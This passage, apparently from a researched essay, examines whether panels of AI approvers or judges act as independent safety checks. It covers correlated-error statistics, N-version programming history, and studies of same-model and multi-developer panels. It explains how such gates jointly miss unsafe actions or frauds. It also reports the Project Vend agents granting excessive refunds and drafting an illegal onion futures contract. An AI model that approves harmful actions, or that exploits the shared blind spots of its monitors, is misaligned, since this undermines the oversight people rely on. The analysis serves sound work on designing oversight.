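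0.9 × 0.01 × 0.055 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.005 = 0.07 percent

of cases. Two independent approvers would both be wrong in 0.25 percent, and two copies of A in 1.69 percent.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later paper on the same models, considers a negative covariance unlikely in practice but adds that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case. This is because the average of (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, so a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. If A–A and B–B pairs fail together equally often, mixing the methods can't make joint failure more likely. If B is much worse than A, two copies of A may be the better panel. For example, if every case is equally hard and A is wrong 5 percent of the time while B is wrong 20 percent of the time, two copies of A fail together in 0.25 percent of cases and the mixed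 pair in 1 percent.

Forcing teams to work differently also has drawbacks. Airbus used diverse software in its A320 flight controls, though the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between the software engineers and the system engineers, which was an important defense against mistakes in the requirements. Two teams that work from the same wrong requirement can both fail because of it, even if they use different programming languages.

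### The effective number of votes

A convenient summary of a correlated panel is the number of independent votes it is worth. To derive it, score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. With an error rate of ε, each score has a variance of ε(1 − ε), and any two scores have a covariance of φε(1 − ε). The average of n scores then has a variance of

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (n − 1)φ] / n

while the average of m independent scores has a variance of ε(1 − ε)/m. The two are equal when

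m = n / [1 + (n − 1)φ]

This m is the effective number of votes. Fortuna and Bertalanič take the formula from survey statistics, where it corrects for the tendency of people in the same group to give similar answers. As n grows, m approaches 1/φ but never exceeds it. With φ = 0.3, three approvers are worth 1.9 independent votes, seven are worth 2.5, and a hundred are worth 3.3, which is close to the limit.

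The formula is based on how much the panel's average vote varies, not on how often all its members are wrong at once. Under unanimity, the seven-member common-cause panel has the same false approval rate as 1.4 independent approvers, and the seven-member mixed-difficulty panel has the same rate as 2.9. The formula gives 2.5 for both. It is useful as a quick warning against counting seven votes as seven independent ones, but it should not replace measuring how often the whole panel fails.

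Fortuna and Bertalanič also derive a limit on how much majority voting can change accuracy when the voters are repeated samples of the same model answering yes-or-no questions. The limit is 2p(1 − p)(1 − φ), where p is the accuracy of one sample, and it holds for any number of samples. If p is 80 percent and φ is 0.9, so that repeated samples usually give the same answer, voting can change accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points.

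### The error that a large panel cannot vote away

In the common-cause example, the approvers either share an answer completely or not at all. More often, one would expect a shared influence to push all of them some way toward the same answer. The model that Li and Hai use for this has long been standard in credit risk, where one recession can cause many borrowers to default. Each approver has a hidden score,

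Z = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × e

where W is the same for every approver and represents how misleading the case is, and e is the approver's own random variation. Both follow the standard bell curve. An approver is right if its score is below a cutoff c, and wrong if it is above. The cutoff is set by the approver's accuracy p through c = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x (the capital letter has nothing to do with the correlation φ). For an accuracy of 80 percent, c is 0.842. The latent correlation ρ is the correlation between two approvers' hidden scores.

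In a very large panel, the individual variations e cancel out. Half of them are above zero, so the majority is wrong whenever √ρ × W is above the cutoff. The probability of this is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

If each approver is 80 percent accurate and ρ = 0.58, close to the average Li and Hai estimated for pairs of models from different families, the formula gives an error floor of Φ(−0.842/√0.58) = Φ(−1.105), or 13.5 percent. A single approver is wrong 20 percent of the time, so even an unlimited number of additional approvers removes only about a third of the errors. The floor would be 4.3 percent with ρ = 0.24 and 18 percent with ρ = 0.85.

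Li and Hai prove that if the votes are correlated on both good and bad proposals, some minimum error remains under every rule that uses only the votes, including rules that weight them or change the threshold. The threshold still matters a great deal because it determines how the remaining error divides between false approvals and false rejections. To reduce error below this minimum, the panel needs something like new evidence about the case, rather than more votes of the same kind.

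### Why φ and ρ must not be mixed

The latent correlation ρ compares hidden scores, while φ compares only right-or-wrong records. Turning a score into a yes or a no discards information: two approvers may have nearly the same score but fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. This makes φ smaller than ρ, and how much smaller depends on the error rate. The conversion is

φ = [P(both wrong) − ε²] / [ε(1 − ε)]

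where P(both wrong) comes from a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ. For ρ = 0.58, φ is about 0.39 if approvers are wrong half the time, 0.35 if they are wrong 20 percent of the time, and 0.26 if they are wrong 5 percent of the time.

Using ρ in a formula meant for φ, or the reverse, gives badly wrong answers. For the approvers with 80 percent accuracy, ρ is 0.58 and φ is 0.35, so their effective number of votes can't exceed 1/0.35, or about 2.8. Using ρ there would give a limit of 1.7 and undervalue the panel. Using φ in the formula for the large-panel error would give about 8 percent instead of 13.5 percent and make the panel look much safer than it is.

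The latent and ordinary correlations are easy to confuse because different papers use the same letter for them. Li and Hai write ρ for the latent correlation, while Anchan and Sen, and also Fortuna and Bertalanič, write ρ for the ordinary correlation φ.

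## Approvers that run on the same base model

The easiest way for the manufacturer to get three approvers is to run one model three times. It pays one supplier, and it can add a fourth approver by changing a number in a settings file. How much protection this provides depends on what still differs between the approvers.

Approvers that run on the same base model can give different answers partly by chance. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every option, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, while at temperature 1 it draws according to the model's probabilities. Suppose the model, given a forged invoice, assigns 90 percent to "approve" and 10 percent to "reject". At a temperature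 of 0.7, the software would draw "approve" 96 percent of the time, and three approvers would all approve the forgery 88 percent of the time.

The operator can also give each approver its own instructions and role, such as looking for signs of fraud or checking the payment against company policy. But their knowledge of invoices and banks still comes from the same training. If the training text contained a common misconception about how companies confirm a change of account, it will probably affect all three approvers, and telling them to look more carefully will do little to supply the knowledge they lack.

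Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of error in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. If a model lacks a fact, every sample fails in the same way, but reasoning mistakes vary between samples, so a vote can recover the right answer. They cite an experiment in which taking the most common of many sampled solutions raised a model's accuracy on grade-school math problems by 17.9 percentage points. Their paper combines other researchers' findings and doesn't test the distinction itself. They also admit that they can't tell in advance which kind of error a task will produce.

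### Asking one model several times

Li and Hai compared the overlap between repeated answers from one model with the overlap between answers from different models. They had 28 models each approve or reject 1,557 items with known answers. Twenty were open-weight models (anyone can download and run them) from ten families, and the other eight, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, ran on outside companies' servers.

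| Task | Items | A good item | A bad item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 400 | A claim that the evidence supports | A claim that the evidence contradicts |
| Math | 400 | A correct worked solution | A solution with one arithmetic error, carried through to the final answer |
| Code review | 357 | A program that passes its tests | A program with one small change that makes it fail a test |
| Truthfulness | 400 | A true answer to a question | A plausible misconception |

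Every model voted on every item four times, once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7, for a total of 174,384 votes. The models had to answer with a single word, without reasoning first.

Between repeated samples of one model, the latent correlation ρ had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Between open-weight models from different families, it averaged about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. For approvers that are wrong 20 percent of the time, a ρ of 0.84 corresponds to a φ of about 0.60, so any number of them would be worth at most 1.7 independent votes, compared with about 2.8 for models from different families. At the median ρ of 1.00, a second and third approver would always vote the same way as the first.

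The extra votes therefore helped very little. Li and Hai scored each panel by its loss, which is the share of good items it rejected plus the share of bad items it approved, with the second share weighted by how serious those mistakes are. A majority of three samples from one model reduced the loss by an average of 0.001, while the average loss across all majority panels in their main analysis was about 0.60. Even the best choice of threshold cut the loss of same-model panels by only about 2 percent.

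The median of 1.00 is the highest value that Li and Hai's estimation method can return, so it is safer to read it as "almost identical" than as "identical". They also excluded models that approved or rejected more than 95 percent of the good items or of the bad ones, because the method is unreliable when a model nearly always votes the same way. This leaves out the most accurate approvers, which are the ones an operator would want for a large payment.

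One-word answers also leave little room for random variation, since a single draw decides the vote. Li and Hai therefore had five of the models vote again on 200 fact-checking items, but reason before giving a verdict. On bad items, the correlation between samples of the same model fell from 1.00 to 0.80, with an uncertainty range of 0.60 to 0.98. This was still much higher than the average correlation between different models, which was 0.38 when they reasoned on the same task.

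### A million steps without an error

Voting among copies of one model has worked well in at least one experiment. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 1 percent of moves wrong would typically fail after about a hundred moves.

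Each agent in the experiment made just one move. Its prompt contained the rules, a strategy that always works, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned its move and the new position, and the software passed both to the next agent, so no agent had to keep track of a long history.

To settle each move, the software collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. Three identical answers in a row were enough, and a split led to more votes. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and there is only one wrong alternative, a required lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

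p^k / [p^k + (1 − p)^k]

With p = 99 percent and a lead of three, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a million moves, so the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error would be about one in three. A lead of four raises that chance to 99 percent. Because each additional vote in the lead divides the error rate by about 99, the required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. GPT-4.1 mini had a lower error rate than this example, on the order of one in a thousand for answers of ordinary length, which a lead of three would reduce to about one in a billion.

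The software also rejected answers as suspect if they were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and requested new ones. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time. In one of these long answers, the model concluded that three moves were legal, although the instructions specified exactly one, and its reasoning went back and forth until it hit the length limit.

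Discarding long or misformatted answers mattered mainly because several samples could be wrong on the same move. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two answers were both wrong. If the errors were independent, there should have been at most one or two such moves in the whole puzzle. There were many more when the software accepted long answers and repaired formatting mistakes, and fewer when it discarded those answers.

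The system solved the puzzle without a mistake. In an earlier trial, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. This looks very different from Li and Hai's near-identical votes, even though the temperature in the puzzle was only 0.1. One likely reason is that the model wrote out its working over a few hundred tokens, so a slip could happen in many places. Another is that the prompt gave it all the rules and strategy it needed, so its remaining errors were mostly lapses in carrying them out.

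Even so, the vote nearly failed on move 10,241, which took 18 votes to settle, far more than any other. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues quote, the model made the same illegal move because it mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. These answers differed only in how they recorded the new position, so the software counted them as different answers, which split the votes for the illegal move. Meyerson and colleagues could not explain why this position was so hard.

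### When the most likely answer is wrong

The method works only if, as Meyerson and colleagues state, no wrong answer is more likely than the right one on any move. Voting favors the model's most likely answer whether or not it is correct, so when this condition fails, voting makes the error more likely. Suppose the manufacturer's base model approves a certain type of forged invoice 60 percent of the time. By the same formula, a vote that requires a lead of three would approve it 77 percent of the time, and a lead of six would raise that to 92 percent.

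In the puzzle, the experimenters could check this condition in advance because they knew the right move at every step. They tested several models on a sample of moves, calculated the lead they needed and chose the cheapest suitable model. To do the same for payments, an operator needs past cases in which someone has established the truth, including enough frauds of each type.

Some parts of an approval resemble a move in the puzzle. For example, the account number on an invoice either matches the number on file or doesn't, and an approver that gets this wrong has probably made a random error. Repeating the question should help, though ordinary software could compare the numbers with less computation. But deciding whether the supplier really changed banks requires judgment from incomplete evidence, and repeated samples may all be biased in the same direction.

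Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from devising one, and their main experiment tests only whether agents can carry one out. In a preliminary test of devising plans, agents broke multiplication problems into parts and voted on each part. They solved all the five-digit problems and 95 percent of the six-digit ones. Meyerson and colleagues expect that other tasks may need more than repeated sampling, and suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models.

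### A manager on the same model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an approver that worked on real transactions. Anthropic and a partner company, Andon Labs, had an agent named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked Claudius into discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic added tools and a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash with the title of CEO. Cash told Claudius that every financial decision needed CEO approval.

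After Cash arrived as the shop's CEO, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of items given away fell by half. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A discount usually costs a shop part of the price, while a refund or store credit costs it the whole sale. The shop did start to make money, though Anthropic says this was possibly in spite of Cash.

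Anthropic explains that Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, which it finds unsurprising "given that they're the same underlying model". In this phase Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on Sonnet 4.5. One episode fits this explanation. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent objected, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. If one agent didn't connect the request with that law, the other was likely to miss the connection too, because both ran on the same model.

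Cash, the CEO agent, and Claudius shared a chat channel as well as a base model. Cash set sales targets there, and Claudius reported its results. Some conversations went on all night and drifted into messages about "eternal transcendence". When Claudius asked for permission to refund a customer, Cash may have approved because of its training or because of the hours of mutual encouragement it had just read. Separating these explanations would have required testing a CEO on a different model in the same channel, and a CEO on the same model that saw only the request, but Anthropic reports neither test.

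The eight-to-one ratio is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the approved requests deserved approval. Cash may not have caused the whole fall in discounts. Anthropic says that better prompts also reduced unwise discounts, and that employees had begun to tire of asking for them.

### Whether roles and prompts make a difference

Claudius and Cash had different jobs and instructions but still shared weaknesses. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, measured how independent agents on the same model become when they are given different roles. Three agents on GPT-5.5 Chat had to decide whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The skeptic looked for contradictions and gaps, the advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checked details such as names and quantities. The agents first judged each case alone, then read one another's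 arguments and gave a final verdict. Ji calculated φ for each pair of roles on six sets of test cases.

| Pair of roles | Lowest φ | Highest φ | All cases pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic and advocate | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Skeptic and domain expert | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Advocate and domain expert | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Telling the skeptic to look for reasons to reject made its errors less like those of the other two roles, at least on some kinds of cases. The advocate and the domain expert behaved almost like a single voter on every set of cases. If the three roles had equal error rates, the panel would be worth between 1.1 and 1.4 independent votes, depending on the set of cases.

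The voting rule wasted some of this small benefit. Any two agents could decide, and the skeptic's veto applied only if there was no majority, so the advocate and the domain expert could outvote the skeptic, the only agent that sometimes judged differently. An approval gate that applied the skeptic's veto first would keep more of the benefit, but it would also block more safe actions.

The correlations probably overstate the effect of the shared model, because the agents had read one another's arguments before giving the verdicts that Ji compared. Ji also had no panel of different models as a baseline.

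Rewording the role descriptions didn't solve the problem either. Ji had software rewrite them in seven ways and tested the results on 120 new cases. The panel got the same 49 cases wrong with the original descriptions and with every rewrite. The best rewrite corrected seven cases, all of which the panel had previously declined to decide, and no other rewrite solved a case that this one missed. Forty of the 49 errors were supported claims that the panel rejected, so in an approval system they would mostly have been false rejections. We can therefore learn less from them about how the panel would handle a fraud.

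Ji tried four temperature settings between 0 and 1 on two of the datasets, and accuracy varied by no more than two percentage points, though Ji ran each setting only once. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on judging how two sentences relate. It found that the panel remained far from independent even when the prompts and temperatures were changed.

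*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that kept the roles further apart. Two agents on a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 9B, separately proposed quotations for and against a claim. Ordinary software checked each quotation against the passage it came from. A third agent, the auditor, then judged what each quotation established, without knowing which agent had proposed it or for which side. The software kept the quotations that the auditor and the proposer interpreted the same way and derived a verdict from them. If none were left, it gave no verdict. For comparison, the same model also judged each claim in a single step, without separate roles.

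All the procedures received the same evidence on 300 claims, and the roles produced a verdict on 166. The roles were wrong on 7 of the 121 claims that the single judge got right, and on 29 of the 45 that it got wrong. The correlation between their errors (φ) was therefore about 0.63, even though the agents never discussed the claims and the auditor worked from deliberately limited information. In an earlier trial, where the system had to find its own evidence, the single judge also failed on all 22 claims that the roles got wrong. A large overlap was to be expected in that trial, because the model was right on only 39 of the 100 claims.

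Pavlíček and colleagues also asked the single judge five times at temperature 0, shuffling the evidence each time and taking the majority verdict. This raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 196 out of 300. Letting the roles overrule the single judge whenever they reached a verdict gave 195. Each method used about five times as much text as a single judgment and gained about three percentage points. The gain from repetition isn't dependable, since asking the judge eight times in an earlier trial gave two fewer correct verdicts than asking it once.

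A role can make an approver better without making it more independent. If an instruction tells every approver to confirm new bank details by phone, each will catch more frauds, but they may all miss the same remaining ones. So the small gains above don't necessarily conflict with He and Yu's finding that a panel with generic roles let through far more unsafe actions than one with specialist roles. He and Yu's full system also used four base models, and they didn't report how the roles affected the correlation between approvers on any one of them.

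Developers can also create variety by training copies of a model separately. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares two judges built from one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with the same additional training but different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same experiment. Adding the second copy to the panel increased the effective number of votes by only 0.11.

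## Approvers built by different developers

The manufacturer could instead run its three approvers on models from three different companies. This resembles N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, but writing every program several times was so expensive that mainly people working on safety-critical systems pursued it. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with the approach.

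### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The classic test of separate development is the experiment mentioned earlier, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read data representing radar reflections, check them against a list of conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and answered questions by email so that nobody got an accidental hint.

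Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Each got a different set, because a shared set might have filtered the same mistakes out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

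Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of cases, and six of those never failed. Yet on some cases eight programs failed at once. The average program failed on 0.0007 of the cases. If the failures had been independent, a majority vote among three programs would have failed on at most about 3 × 0.0007² of them, or 1.5 in a million. The actual average for three-program votes was 40 in a million, more than 20 times as high. Voting still made the software roughly 17 times more reliable, though Littlewood and colleagues put the gain at about ten times.

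Knight and Leveson had suspected that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and when they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Programs could still fail on the same input without containing similar mistakes. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults behind the joint failures. Many looked unrelated, and some were in completely different parts of the programs. The faults were connected by what the programs had to compute for those particular inputs.

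Two approvers could pass the same forged invoice for different reasons. One might misread the account number while the other assumes that the supplier has changed banks. An operator who finds two different mistakes in their explanations can't conclude that the approvers fail independently.

### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested casual programming by a class of students. They argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions of a program, 82 faults were removed before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

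In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, and that they had found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested this. They also cited a NASA-led project in which four universities produced 20 versions using a method close to UCLA's. Voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002, but the data again ruled out independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which came out of that project, explains why redundancy's success with hardware doesn't show that it will work for software. Engineers generally accept that duplicate hardware parts wear out independently, but software fails because of design faults, and several versions may fail on the same input.

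Knight and Leveson have the stronger case, partly because they concluded only that the programs in their experiment did not fail independently, not that voting was useless. Their critics needed to show that a better process would make failures independent, but they had no measurements of joint failures to support this. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli go further and argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

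One of the former students also argued that a vote produces a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors at the same time, because no majority forms when their wrong outputs differ. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no output has failed too. For an approval gate, though, stopping is often safer than approving a wrong action. For example, Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed.

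Two programs that each produce 241 results can be wrong in different ways, so comparing their results can reveal an error. Approvers that vote yes or no have less of this protection, because any two that are wrong about a fraudulent invoice will both approve it.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for misconceptions shared by language models from different companies. They used the models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option.

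| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random picking is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even people who had never met might choose the same one. The 60 percent figure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so the manufacturer can't use it to estimate how often two approvers will be wrong about the same invoice.

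On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and a shared architecture (the basic design of the network) raised it by 7.6. On Helm, the estimated increase was only 2.2 points for a shared developer, but about 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with two average models.

An operator who replaces two mediocre approvers with two excellent ones from different companies should therefore expect fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be more alike. This may be partly because many of the questions that very good models still miss have a misleading option or a faulty answer key.

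Models from different companies may still be related. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two models.

They also simulated one model grading another. The grader accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own developer. The proposer's model therefore matters as much as the approvers' models, because approvers from the same developer as the proposer are more likely to share the mistake behind the proposal.

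In another simulation, 20 firms each ranked the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the overlap in rejections may not all be error. But an applicant rejected by one model can't rely on getting an independent assessment from the next.

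### Nine models on one panel

For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured φ directly, which is different from measuring agreement on wrong answers. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct. The models were wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the pairs.

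The average φ between two models was 0.39. This is about what Li and Hai's figure for models from different families implies once converted from ρ. The nine votes were therefore worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. Five models already provided 1.96, and a panel of any size with the same average correlation could not exceed 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9 percent of those, whereas the majority was right only 63.1 percent of the time when at least one model disagreed. Unanimity was therefore informative, but nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right in about 99.99 percent of their unanimous verdicts.

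Choosing models from different companies barely helped. Two models from the same company had a φ of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for two from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.93 votes, less than before. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike, with an average φ of 0.46.

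More complex ways of combining the votes didn't solve the problem. A simple majority was right on 72 percent of the pairs, while independent judges would have reached about 94 percent. Kohli tried one method that estimates each model's error rates from the votes alone and another that gives more weight to models with a better record. Across four datasets, neither closed more than 11 percent of the gap. A third method, which accounts for overlapping errors, closed 21 percent of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. One would expect this kind of result from Li and Hai's proof that some error remains under every rule based only on votes.

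However, many of the errors are debatable. Kohli deliberately took a third of the pairs from those that people disagreed about most, and 36 of the 51 pairs that the whole panel got wrong came from that third. On average, 35 percent of the people had chosen the panel's label. The dataset therefore probably exaggerates how often all the models would be wrong about a clear-cut case, but it doesn't seem to exaggerate the correlation. On another task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was right 92.7 percent of the time, but φ averaged 0.44 and the nine votes were worth 1.99 independent ones.

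### Votes on payouts and points of law

In a prediction market, people bet on whether something will happen, and someone must later decide whether it happened so that the market can pay the winners. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave this job to DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model (GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text, GPT-4o in its results tables). The test used 1,189 questions that the market Kalshi had already settled, so no payouts depended on the models' votes.

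The models each answered between 81.2 and 82.4 percent of the questions correctly. Their majority vote was right on 82.9 percent, six more questions than the best model alone. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 91 percent. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so the three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes.

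A rule requiring unanimity would have had the same weakness. The three models agreed on 978 questions and were wrong on 11.7 percent of them, compared with about 1 percent if their errors had been independent. When their average stated confidence was above roughly the midpoint for all questions, their unanimous answers were right 97.9 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for the other unanimous answers.

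One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least 800 billion dollars from Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes. The search results put the House version's cuts at about 625 billion and indicated that the Senate version would cut over 200 billion more. All three models interpreted these figures correctly but answered no because no source confirmed that a bill had become law. The correct answer was yes. Kota classifies this as a shared bias toward caution, although a source reporting the signing would presumably have corrected their answers. All three models received the same search results for every question, so their correlation reflects shared evidence as well as similar training.

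*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models answered from memory, without internet access, so they could not look up the same sources. On the questions that models got wrong, they chose the same one of the three wrong options 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent by itself.

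Manrique and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors. The panel's makeup also contributed, because the weakest model, which was 57.7 percent accurate, had a vote equal in weight to Gemini's. Correlation caused most of the loss in accuracy, since fifteen independent voters with the panel's average accuracy would have been right almost every time, but dropping the weak models might have recovered some of it.

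They also found that models resembled others of similar ability more than others from the same company. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they counted right answers as well as wrong ones, and two models that are nearly always right must agree most of the time, so their comparison is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than Kim and colleagues', which used only questions both models got wrong.

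### Where voting helped

How useful a panel looks depends on the judge it replaces. Kohli points out that earlier research in favor of panels compared them with the average judge, not the best one. In a further test, described below, three models read pages about hazardous chemicals. The results of the four tests look quite different depending on whether the panel is compared with the average judge or the best one.

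| Task | Models | Average model | Best model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences | 9 | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Prediction-market questions | 3 | 82.0% | 82.4% | 82.9% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Chemical hazards | 3 | 86.2% | 100% | 98.9% |

The majority did better than the average model on every task, and on Colombian law it beat 11 of the 15 models. This makes it useful to an operator who doesn't know which model is best. Identifying the best model requires cases with known answers, and that model may not be the best at other work. Qwen3-32B was the best of Kohli's nine models on one collection of sentence pairs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on another.

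The chemical test is the most favorable to voting. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-3B read images of web pages from the European Chemicals Agency. Each model had to list a substance's official hazard codes, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole list was correct. The models processed each of nine substances ten times. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, Gemini failed 7 times and Qwen failed 30 times.

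Voting corrected 36 of these 37 failures. The exception was a run on acetone, where the call to Gemini failed for technical reasons. With two models left, a code counted only if both reported it, so when one model omitted a code, the panel did too. An approval gate also needs a rule for when an approver doesn't respond, and that rule should be tested as thoroughly as the approvers.

Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, although independent errors would have produced about three such runs. This doesn't show that their errors were independent, because the result rests on only four substances. All of Gemini's failures were on one, and all of Qwen's were on the other three. If one substance and, separately, three substances were drawn at random from the seven with more than one hazard code, the chance of no overlap would be four in seven. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude only that voting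 protected against the weakest model but wasn't clearly better than the best one.

Having the models vote on each hazard code separately also helped. If one omitted the first code and another omitted the second, each code still had two votes. Different mistakes cannot cancel out this way in a single vote to approve or reject a payment.

Most of this evidence comes from quizzes and labeling tasks, and overall accuracy doesn't measure how many unsafe actions a panel would approve. One exception, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), tested language-model judges on 560 agent actions that a gate should block. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both failed to stop 31 of them, compared with about 7 expected if their errors were independent. Two models from the same developer, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus, both failed to stop 35, compared with about 8 expected under independence. These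 counts treat a referral to a person as a failure to stop the action. Using two developers made very little difference in this comparison.

### Why the errors coincide

One possible reason approvers from different developers fail together is that some cases are hard for any approver, as Eckhardt and Lee proposed for software. Another is that the models learned the same misconceptions from similar training. The two recent estimates of how much difficulty contributes differ widely. Kohli attributes 6.8 percent of the panel's accuracy gap to difficulty, while Yang attributes between 31.8 and 61.8 percent of the judges' excess joint failures to it.

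The two estimates define difficulty differently. Kohli sorted sentence pairs into three levels of difficulty by how much people disagreed about them, then calculated how a panel would perform if each model made mistakes at its usual rate within each level, but independently of the other models. Yang measured how hard an action was for a pair of models by counting how many of the other automated checkers missed it.

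An experienced clerk might easily recognize a forged invoice that most language models accept because of a misconception in their training text. This invoice is easy by Kohli's measure, so difficulty can't explain why several models miss the forgery. Yang's measure counts it as hard because the other models miss it too, so Yang's figure can include shared misconceptions that Kohli's leaves out. Under Eckhardt and Lee's definition, which is broader still, difficulty accounts for the entire overlap in failures between separately written programs, whatever made a case hard.

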